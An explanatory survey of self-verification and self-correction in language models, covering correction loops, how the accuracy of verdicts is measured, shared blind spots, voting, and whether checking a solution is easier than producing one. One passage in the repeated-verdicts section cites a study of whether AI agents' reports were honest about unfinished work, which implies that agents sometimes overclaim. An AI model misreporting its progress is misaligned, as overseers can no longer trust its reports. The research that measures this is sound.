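# Self-verification and self-correction as separate steps in language-model reasoning

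## Solving, judging and revising as three separate operations

A language model can write a solution to a problem in mathematics, planning or coding, then judge whether the solution meets the conditions of the task, which is called self-verification. It can then write a new solution based on the old one and the judgement, which is called self-correction or revision. Many systems repeat both steps in a correction loop until the model accepts a solution or reaches a limit. A model can be good at judging and poor at revising, or the other way round, so the accuracy of the whole loop reveals little about how well it does either.

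*SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete run of such a loop. The problem, from a competition mathematics dataset, is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out that the number must end in 0 and that its digits must sum to a multiple of 3. It then tried candidates in roughly increasing order (20, 200, 2020 and so on), skipped 220 and 2220, and stopped at 202020, which is 30 × 6,734.

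Next the model was given the problem and the answer 202020 and asked whether the answer was right. It listed the conditions and found that 202020 met all of them except "least". To test that condition, it tried smaller numbers, reached 2220, whose digits add up to 6, and judged 202020 incorrect. The last prompt gave the model the problem, the old answer and this analysis. The model then worked out that the number needs three 2s, because one 2 gives a digit sum of 2, two give 4 and three give 6. It answered 2220, which is correct.

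### Inputs, outputs and prompts

The three operations differ in their inputs and outputs. Here *x* is the task, *y*ⱼ is solution number *j* (counting from zero) and *r*ⱼ is the text of the judgement on that solution.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | the task *x* | a solution *y*₀ |
| Judging (self-verification) | the task *x* and one solution *y*ⱼ | a judgement *r*ⱼ, which a rule reduces to the verdict *J*(*r*ⱼ): 1 for correct, 0 for incorrect |
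| Revising (self-correction) | the task *x* and all earlier pairs (*y*₀, *r*₀), …, (*y*ⱼ, *r*ⱼ) | a new solution *y*ⱼ₊₁ |

The simplest revising step would receive only solutions and verdicts. SETS also passes on the full text of each judgement, which is why the number 2220 reached the reviser.

All three operations use chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its conclusion. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model sorts four words alphabetically. The fourth step drops "hypochlorite", yet the fifth gives all four words in the right order. The error location, the first step where the reasoning goes wrong, is step four, although the final answer is right. Anyone who asks for a verdict therefore has to decide whether it concerns the answer or the reasoning.

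Each output is also a random sample. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program picks a token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Chen and colleagues use 0.7 for solving, judging and revising, so the same solution can pass judging on one call and fail on the next. A fresh attempt, sampled from the original prompt without the earlier attempts, will also sometimes be right where the first was wrong, so a revising step should be credited only if it does better than a fresh attempt.

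The SETS judging prompt for mathematics contains the problem and a "proposed answer". It instructs the model to test the answer against the problem by identifying all the conditions in the problem and reasoning step by step about whether the answer satisfies each. The model must finish with one of two fixed sentences, "The proposed answer is correct" or "The proposed answer is incorrect". In the multiple-of-30 case, the judgement gives a verdict and a reason but does not identify the error in the first solution, which had skipped 220 and 2220.

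The revising prompt contains the problem, a set of answer-analysis pairs, and an instruction to reason step by step towards a correct answer. It has no instruction to repair the old text, and the revision in the example starts again from the divisibility rule without mentioning 202020.

A mechanical rule turns the judgement into a verdict. The verdict is 0 if the text contains a phrase such as "solution is incorrect" and 1 otherwise. Acceptance is the default, so a judgement that breaks off before its last line would count as acceptance. On a verdict of 1, the loop stops and returns the current solution. On a verdict of 0, the model revises the solution and the new version goes back to the judge, up to a maximum of *n* revisions. If the judge has rejected every earlier solution, the loop returns revision number *n* without judging it, which means that with *n* = 1 it returns every revision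 unchecked.

SETS runs *m* of these loops in parallel and then applies majority voting, which returns the most common of the *m* answers and breaks ties at random. Majority voting can also be used without the loops, on many solutions sampled directly from the original prompt.

### Where judging runs into revising

The model had already written down 2220 by the time it rejected 202020. Its revision may come from the new derivation it shows, or the model may have copied a number from the prompt and built an argument around it. We can't tell which from the transcript, so the case is good evidence of judging but weak evidence of revising.

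The problem itself is part of the cause. To show that a number is not the least of its kind, a judge has to produce a smaller one, which means doing some of the solving, though not necessarily all of it. The judge could have stopped at 22200, which is also a multiple of 30 below 202020. That judgement would have been sound and would have left the reviser to find the least number. Checking the other conditions doesn't reveal the answer, since a judge can reject a number that does not end in 0 without any idea of what the right answer is.

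In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) use prompt instructions to separate judging from revising in some of their tests. For short-answer reasoning questions, they instruct the critic not to generate a new answer and use a separate call for the revision. They combine the two steps for Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. In those tests, they use a single prompt to have the model check each clause and, if it finds errors, give a corrected assignment in the same response.

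### Verdicts, critiques, scores, votes and tools

The judging prompt in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) has three lines to fill in: a verdict (correct or incorrect), a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a brief explanation. These can be inconsistent with one another, though researchers often use any one of them as a proxy for the others.

A critique is text about what is wrong with a solution, and it may contradict the verdict that follows it. In a trip-planning example from SETS, the task required two days in Lyon, three in Amsterdam and seven in Santorini, for a total of ten days because a travel day counts for both cities. The proposed itinerary met these requirements. The model marked every condition as met, then called the solution incorrect, with a garbled complaint about the days in Amsterdam. The rule uses only the fixed phrase, so the loop recorded a false rejection,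 meaning a correct solution judged incorrect.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to judge and critique answers as separate tasks. Both tasks take a question and an answer; one returns yes or no to whether the answer has flaws, and the other returns a critique. For example, a model summarised a story set in the video game Minecraft as taking place in a medieval kingdom. The flaw verdict was yes, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. The critique task requires the model to criticise even a perfect answer, so a critique alone does not mean the answer was rejected. The team also split revision into two tasks: conditional refinement, where the model receives a critique, and direct refinement, where it receives only the question and the old answer.

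A model's judgement can also be expressed as a confidence score instead of a yes or no. Saunders and colleagues compute the score from the model's token probabilities as Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)), where "Yes" means that the answer has a flaw. Chen and colleagues have the model judge the same solution several times and use the share of "correct" judgements. Converting either score into a verdict requires a threshold. A stricter threshold produces more false rejections but fewer false acceptances, where an incorrect solution passes as correct.

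Majority voting doesn't judge any individual solution. If six samples out of ten gave 202020 for the digits problem, voting would return 202020 without checking it against the word "least" in the problem. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) excludes voting from its definition of self-correction because voting doesn't refine any answer and relies on the model already producing the right one reasonably often. For the same reasons, it excludes methods that rank samples and keep the best one, though these methods may use self-verification to rank them.

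Checks by outside tools add information that the model did not have. A code interpreter runs the program, a proof assistant tests each inference, and a search engine finds a document. The extreme case is a perfect verifier, usually an answer key, which researchers use in place of the model's own judgement when they want to study revision alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction without outside feedback, after finding that several reported successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. System builders have since moved towards tools. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost every new system it covers bases its critique on an external signal such as program execution or retrieval.

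### One name for the whole loop

Most of this literature calls the entire cycle "self-correction", and Huang and colleagues complained in 2023 that the definition varied from paper to paper. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) use the term most broadly, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*. In their framework, a language model produces an output, a critic model uses the task and that output to generate feedback, and a refine model uses all three to produce a new output. The critic and refine models perform the judging and revising operations of SETS, except that the refine model receives one attempt, while the SETS reviser receives the whole history.

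Pan and colleagues sort methods along five dimensions: the kind of error, the source of the feedback, its format (a number or ordinary language), the time of the correction, and the way the model uses the feedback. Correction can happen during training, while the model is generating an answer, or afterwards, which they call post hoc. The scheme helps readers navigate the literature, but it puts training on human ratings under the same heading as a model rereading its own arithmetic. SETS falls within a small part of the scheme, in which the model itself gives feedback in words after the solution is complete.

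Kamoi and colleagues define self-correction more narrowly, as something that happens only when the model is in use, never in training. It usually has three stages: initial response, feedback and refinement. Direct refinement skips the feedback stage. They call an experimental setting "fair" if the initial response had the best prompt and the best information available, and "unfair" if, say, the system could search the web while revising but not while solving. In that unfair setting, any gain may come from the search. They call settings that use an answer key unrealistic, because someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model. In their checklist for researchers, they recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for instance by the accuracy of error detection, as well as the final score.

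### The test sets

To know whether a verdict was right, an experimenter needs tasks with answers that a program can check. A few collections recur:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic; its test part has 1,319.
- MATH has 12,500 competition problems. Chen and colleagues use a subset of 500, known as MATH 500, and the digits problem comes from it.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students. The 2024 and 2025 papers supply 60 problems.
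- Natural Plan contains planning tasks: 1,600 in which the model must order cities by the direct flights between them, and 1,000 in which it must fit meetings around travel times.

GSM8K is now easy for good models, so it provides few errors for studying correction. The strongest model in Li's experiments solved 94% of a harder set of 500 GSM8K problems, leaving only 30 wrong solutions to judge and revise.

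### What a single "review your answer" prompt hides

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use one instruction for both judging and revising. They tell the model that "there might be an error in the solution above" and ask it to correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution. The experimenter sees a first and a second answer but no separate verdict on the first.

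Each outcome of a revision has several possible explanations. When a wrong answer comes back unchanged, the model may have accepted it, or it may have rejected it and arrived at the same answer again. When a right answer becomes wrong, the model may have falsely rejected it, or it may have rewritten the solution because the instruction hinted at a mistake. Even when a wrong answer becomes right, the model could have reached the new answer by chance on a second attempt. Kumar and colleagues report the changes in both directions as shares of all problems. Two other rates also measure judging and revising together. The correction rate is the number of wrong-to-right changes divided by the number of first answers that were wrong, and the corruption rate is the number of right-to-wrong changes divided by the number that were right.

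Splitting the prompt into steps does not always separate judging from revising. Huang and colleagues have the model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer the question again with the review in the prompt. The final step runs whatever the review contains, so the model still decides whether to keep or drop the old answer without showing that decision.

Asking a model to verify and correct its work in a single prompt can hide large differences in how well models detect errors. Li took each model's wrong solutions and used one prompt to ask for a verdict and another to ask the model to verify its solution and correct any errors. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as incorrect (81.5%) and fixed 45 (26.8%). Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of 148 (10.1%) but fixed 43 (29.1%). At least 28 of Claude's 43 corrections were to solutions it had judged correct when asked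 only for a verdict, which suggests that it was mostly solving the problems again rather than acting on detected errors.

The study is small, and its models have long been superseded. A model may also judge differently when the same prompt also asks for a correction. Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100% on detection. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may therefore reflect good judgement or a tendency to reject solutions.

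## What a verdict is and how its accuracy is measured

A verdict labels a solution correct or incorrect, so a judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a correct solution (a false rejection) or accept an incorrect one (a false acceptance). Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 950 right and then judges all of its answers. It flags 60% of the wrong answers as incorrect, but also 10% of the right ones.

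| | Judged correct | Judged incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 855 | 95 (false rejections) | 950 |
| Incorrect answers | 20 (false acceptances) | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that fall on wrong answers, here 30 of 125, or 24%. If each flag triggers a revision, about three in four revisions would start from a correct answer.

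Right answers outnumber wrong ones here by 19 to 1, so even with a false rejection rate of 10%, the judge flags many right answers. If the same judge, with the same two rates, checked 1,000 answers of which only 500 were right, it would flag 300 wrong answers and 50 right ones, for a precision of 86%. A precision figure measured on one solver's answers therefore doesn't apply to a better solver's. In a real example, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MATH 500, where about 95% of its first answers were right.

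### What "positive" means

In statistics, the "positive" class is whatever a test is looking for. Papers on self-verification differ on whether the positive class is errors or correct solutions, and Chen and colleagues use both conventions in SETS. In their main results, they count errors as positive, so a false negative is an error that the judge missed. But in an appendix on failed verdicts, they use the heading "False Negative" for a correct plan that the judge rejected.

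*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts correct solutions as positive, while *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) defines recall as the share of errors caught. The choice of positive class also affects precision. In the example above, precision is 24% for the judge's rejections but 97.7% (855 out of 875) for its acceptances.

### Scores that flatter a bad judge

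The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. The judge in the example is right on 885 of 1,000 verdicts, an accuracy of 88.5%. A judge that accepted everything would score 95% but catch no errors.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected. The example judge scores 75% on this measure, and the judge that accepts everything scores 50%. They also balance the test by picking eight of 64 solutions to each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible.

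Testing a judge only on wrong answers, as Li did, has the opposite flaw because it favours a judge that rejects everything. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. In one category of tasks, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every attack in the test but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. All 19 models did better at rejecting invalid work (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting valid work (21.1% to 70.2%). A model that reads and judges a solution directly, instead of writing a program to check it, may have the opposite bias.

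### Two failed verdicts on trip plans

Rates don't reveal where a judgement went wrong. Chen and colleagues print two failed judgements in full, and the mistakes happen at different points.

In one case, the judge wrongly rejected the ten-day plan through Lyon, Amsterdam and Santorini. It ended by objecting that the plan gives Amsterdam three days when it should be "2 days and 4, totaling 3 days", which is the same number. All of its checks were correct, and it made the mistake only when summing up. A rule that counted the marks for each condition, instead of using the last line, would have accepted the plan.

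In the false acceptance, the judge approved a plan for a 16-day trip with five days in Paris, six in Athens, six in Santorini and two in Stockholm. The task lists most flights in the form "Paris and Athens", but one entry, "from Stockholm to Santorini", is one-way. The plan visits Paris, Athens, Santorini and Stockholm in that order, so its last flight goes in the wrong direction. The judge copied "Stockholm to Santorini" correctly into its list of constraints but then marked "Santorini to Stockholm" as correct. Visiting Stockholm before Santorini would have satisfied every condition.

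Chen and colleagues attribute both failures to hallucination, in which a model generates false or nonsensical statements. In the Stockholm plan, the solver and the judge both treated a one-way flight as if it ran in both directions. Counting the marks would not help there, because the mark is wrong, but a short program that compared each flight with the list would catch the error.

### What a judge adds to a solver

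*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested whether a model is worse at judging its own solutions than those of other models. The study used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text, and 21 had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

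The nine tasks include GSM8K, 963 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, and multiple-choice questions on common sense, graduate-level science (the GPQA dataset), and academic knowledge in the sciences and social sciences. The team also generated 1,000 problems each of Boolean satisfiability, Sudoku with 12 blanks, and multiplication of four-by-four matrices. The judging prompt tells the model to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, so it does not suggest that the model may have written the answer itself.

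Their main measure, verifier gain, is the precision of the judge's acceptances minus the solver's accuracy:

gain = *p*·*t* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*) − *p*

Here *p* is the share of solutions that are right, *t* is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The judge in the table gains 97.7% − 95%, or 2.7 percentage points. With a solver that is right half the time, the same judge would gain 19 points. The measure estimates the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps producing solutions until the judge accepts one.

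The estimate can be misleading because it pools all problems. Suppose a solver always gets one problem right and another wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The formula gives a gain of 25 points, but resampling cannot improve the results. Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the solver has some chance of solving every problem. They also tested the estimate on 144 solver-judge pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the real improvement, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

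The study compared how much models gained from judging their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Gains were largest across families and smallest for self-verification, which helped better solvers no more than weaker ones. For the strong reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, the gain from self-verification was close to zero. Post-training made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and better at judging solutions from other families, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Gains were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and satisfiability than in questions that depend on recalling facts.

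Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, counting these phrases provides only weak evidence that a model is checking its work.

The pattern is also partly arithmetic. The gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a solver that is right 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points. A strong model has little room for gain when it judges itself, but many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker and have more errors to remove.

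The false acceptance rate has no such ceiling, so it is better evidence of bias. Stronger solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other model families. In a test on 132 pairs of different models, judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar in content and wording.

### Do solver and judge share blind spots?

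A judge may accept a wrong solution because the error is subtle or because the judge is prone to the same error. Only the second is a shared blind spot. Lu and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because a strong model's own errors might be hard for any judge to detect.

There is good evidence that a stronger model's errors are harder for a judge to detect. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. As the solver became stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of its right ones. Rajput and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-4o mini, and varied the size of the Qwen2.5 model that solved GSM8K problems. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from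 the 14-billion-parameter model. The solver and judge come from different companies, so the increase probably has more to do with the subtlety of the errors than with a common origin.

A stronger judge caught more errors but also rejected some correct answers. On hard MATH problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge cut false acceptance from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

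*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of shared blind spots. Six open models answered questions about medical images, and each model then judged all the wrong answers without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for some judges being more lenient in general and some models' errors being more convincing to every judge. After this adjustment, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher for all six models when the answer was their own.

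A judge can repeat a mistake without seeing the old answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Overall, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers in self-verification. That rate is probably higher than it would be in other fields, since the models are small and, in a separate comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones. Model size and subject matter less readily explain the models' preference for their own errors.

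The layout of the conversation adds another bias, which is easier to remove. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. They calculated the chance that a patch that passed its tests would be rated higher than one that failed. It was 99% when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Telling the model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause the bias. SETS already makes a separate call for judging. However, Jin and colleagues also used a new context for every verdict, and their models still favoured their own errors.

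### What repeated verdicts can cure

Because each verdict is a random sample, taking the majority of several gives a more consistent result. This reduces errors on solutions the judge usually classifies correctly, but increases them on solutions it usually gets wrong. If a wrong solution has a 30% chance of acceptance on each call, the majority of nine independent calls accepts it only 10% of the time. If it has an 80% chance, the majority accepts it 98% of the time.

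Experiments fit this account. In SETS, repeated verdicts separated right solutions from wrong ones better than single verdicts did, but the benefit levelled off quickly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) averages repeated scores instead of counting votes, and its accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recommends three to five votes as a starting point.

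Some judges vary little between repeated verdicts, so there is little noise to remove. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether 774 reports by AI agents had been honest about unfinished work. It judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This suggests that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

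Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, if the solver can produce as many candidates as needed, more votes make the accepted answers less reliable exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. He tested this with verdicts from eight judge models, choosing a judge at random for each call. On MATH 500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting could not filter them out. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

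A stricter rule is to require every one of *k* verdicts to be positive. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how well this works when the judge never rejects a right solution. If *p* is the share of solutions that are right at the start, and *a* is the chance that a particular wrong solution passes one check, the share of right solutions among those that pass all *k* checks is

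*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·E[*a*ᵏ])

where E denotes the average over all wrong solutions. Suppose half the solutions are right and a single check catches 70% of errors. If *a* is 0.3 for every wrong solution, 99.8% of the solutions that survive five checks are right. If *a* varies so that two verdicts on the same wrong solution have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%, which means about twenty times as many errors. The errors that pass the first check tend to be the deceptive ones, and those are likely to pass the next check as well. If a tenth of the wrong solutions always pass, no number of checks can raise the share above 91%.

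A panel of different models helps less than the same number of independent judges would, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that the panel carried only as much information as about two independent votes. On one dataset the panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two others the best member beat the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product data, reports an average correlation between judges' errors of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a judge from another family is therefore more useful than adding one from the same family, but its errors are still far from independent.

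Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptances by asking the same model a narrower question. After the model accepted an answer, it solved the problem again without seeing that answer. If the two answers differed, the researchers turned the difference into a small question about the image, which a separate call to the model answered without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

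## Whether judging a solution is easier than producing one

Jin and colleagues had their models solve problems a second time to catch errors that the first verdicts had missed. If every judgement took that much work, self-verification would have little advantage over sampling more solutions and voting. Much of the optimism about self-verification comes from the argument that judging a solution is easier than producing one. For many problems, checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one, so if a language model carries out the easier check, its verdicts should be right more often than its solutions.

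The claim about computation comes from complexity theory. The class NP contains problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Boolean satisfiability is one of them. A program can check an assignment by reading each clause once, but the number of possible assignments doubles with every extra variable, and a solver may have to search many of them.

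*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning in general by treating a solution as a chain of deductions. The solver has to discover the whole chain, while the judge only has to check that each link is valid. Zhou and colleagues call this difference "verification asymmetry" and credit it to Wei (2025).

A short check can still be unreliable. If a model misreads 1% of the edges in a graph, a check of 20 edges will contain at least one mistake 18% of the time.

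### The objection from retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, accepts that checking a solution often takes less computation than producing one, but denies that this matters for language models. He argues that they do "approximate retrieval", reconstructing a likely continuation word by word from patterns in their training data. A model that runs neither a solving procedure nor a checking procedure gains nothing from the checking procedure being shorter. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4's accuracy at writing plans fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, although ordinary planning programs solved the disguised problems without difficulty. The test did not measure how well GPT-4 judges plans.

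*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested judging directly. GPT-4's critiques of graph colourings sometimes cited edges that the graph did not contain, which should not happen if a model is working through the list of edges. GPT-4 also rejected so many of its own valid solutions that the correction loop lowered accuracy in almost all of the domains tested. The paper calls complexity irrelevant only "to the extent that" models retrieve, and *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), also from Kambhampati's group, qualifies the objection with a similar "if". How far the objection applies therefore depends on how much a given model relies on retrieval for a given task.

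Judging can be easier than producing even when the task is only to recall a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could tell a true version from a false one. The models consistently recognised facts before they could recall them, and recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better. Neither task involves a search, so complexity theory doesn't explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues treat this factual gap as separate from the computational one, and add an aesthetic gap, where a model prefers writing better than any it can produce.

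*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also proves that learning to judge solutions does not require learning to produce them. The proof concerns a judge that scores a solution by how much training has raised the model's probability of writing it. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct solution. If training doubles that chance and leaves the chances of wrong solutions about the same, the judge will score correct solutions above wrong ones, but the model will still almost never write a correct one.

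The paper tests this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. After training, a model with about a billion parameters told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on test graphs, yet could not generate any valid cycles. This shows that a model can judge solutions it cannot produce. It is weaker evidence about self-verification by prompting, because the model was trained for that exact task.

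Chain of thought offers another answer to the objection, because it lets a model write out a check one edge or clause at a time. The check's reliability then depends on how accurately the model does this.

### From single edges to long proofs

Checking a solution is easier than producing one for some tasks but not for others. A graph colouring gives each point a colour so that no two connected points share one. Stechly and colleagues' checking program is a single loop that compares the colours of each pair of connected points. Their task states how many colours to use. If a solver also claimed that four colours were the fewest possible, the judge would have to rule out every colouring with three, and the loop would not help with that.

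The digits problem from SETS has the same difficulty. Rejecting 202020 took only one smaller example, but to accept 2220, a judge has to exclude the 13 smaller positive numbers made of 0s and 2s, or prove that the answer needs three 2s and a final 0. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes more generally that common checks, such as substituting a candidate into the conditions, can confirm the candidate but can't rule out others that the solver missed. Formal proof checking doesn't fully remove the problem. In one scheme the paper surveys, the proof assistant Lean checks each step, but a language model still writes the statements to be proved and determines which cases they cover.

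Some answers cannot be checked just by looking at them. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The problem is to find how much she earns at the weekend. The answer is $169, but nothing about that number shows that it is right. A judge can follow the solver's working, if there is any, or solve the problem again and compare the answers.

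*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that anyone who can solve a question with a single right answer can also judge answers to it, by solving it and comparing. Judging is therefore at most slightly harder than solving, but it may not be any easier. When a question has many right answers, solving can be easier than judging, because the solver needs only one clear example while the judge has to deal with borderline cases. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but telling whether someone else's program stops can be very hard. Judging can still be easy when there are infinitely many right answers, as when the task is to name an odd number, because one simple rule identifies them all.

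Long proofs should be well suited to judging, since each step can be inspected. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. Each model then judged its own steps. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

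That comparison is a weak test of a judge. A judge that marked every step as correct would be right whenever the solver was, so its accuracy would equal the solver's. To beat the solver, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Among the 23 general-purpose models that Pandit and colleagues tested as judges, the weaker ones accepted almost every step.

One of the errors they describe is hard to find by checking links because, as with the least number, the judge had to consider something that was not written in the proof. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof by cases that left out the case where a certain whole number is even. The judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step, but the human markers noticed the missing case.

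*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on university-level proofs. The models wrote proofs for one set of problems and judged 888 proofs that experts had marked. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
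| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was better than GLM-5.2 at writing proofs but much worse at rejecting bad ones. The last column shows that many correct rejections were based on a wrong or incomplete account of the error, which matters if a reviser will use that account. The rejection rates are probably lower than for typical proofs because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

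Researchers disagree about how good a model must be at solving problems to judge proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were only about 10% behind frontier models in balanced accuracy, although they were up to 25% less consistent when judging the same proof repeatedly. In Hard2Verify, by contrast, models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better judges, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging may require a minimum level of that ability.

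### Backward verification

Weng and colleagues found a way to check an answer that is only a number, such as Dana's earnings. They hide one of the numbers in the problem, add the proposed answer as a known fact, and ask the model to work out the hidden number. If the proposed answer is right, the model should be able to recover the hidden number.

Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The model has proposed two answers, 18 and 2. The method turns each answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 more apples than Adam", and replaces Jackie's 10 with an X. Solving for X gives 8 + 2 = 10 for the answer 2, which matches the problem, and 8 + 18 = 26 for the answer 18, which does not.

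The full procedure has four steps:

1. The model samples five solutions to the original problem.
2. It rewrites the question and each proposed answer as a statement.
3. For each answer, the program hides the numbers in the problem one at a time, and the model tries to recover each of them ten times.
4. The program counts the matches and returns the answer with the most.

The method ranks candidate answers without revising them, so it fails if all five are wrong. It also has trouble with irrelevant information. Dana's Friday hours don't affect her weekend earnings, so the model can't recover those hours even from the right answer. Hiding each number in turn reduces this problem. A wrong answer can also pass the test if the model misunderstands how two quantities are related, because it may make the same mistake in both directions and recover the hidden number.

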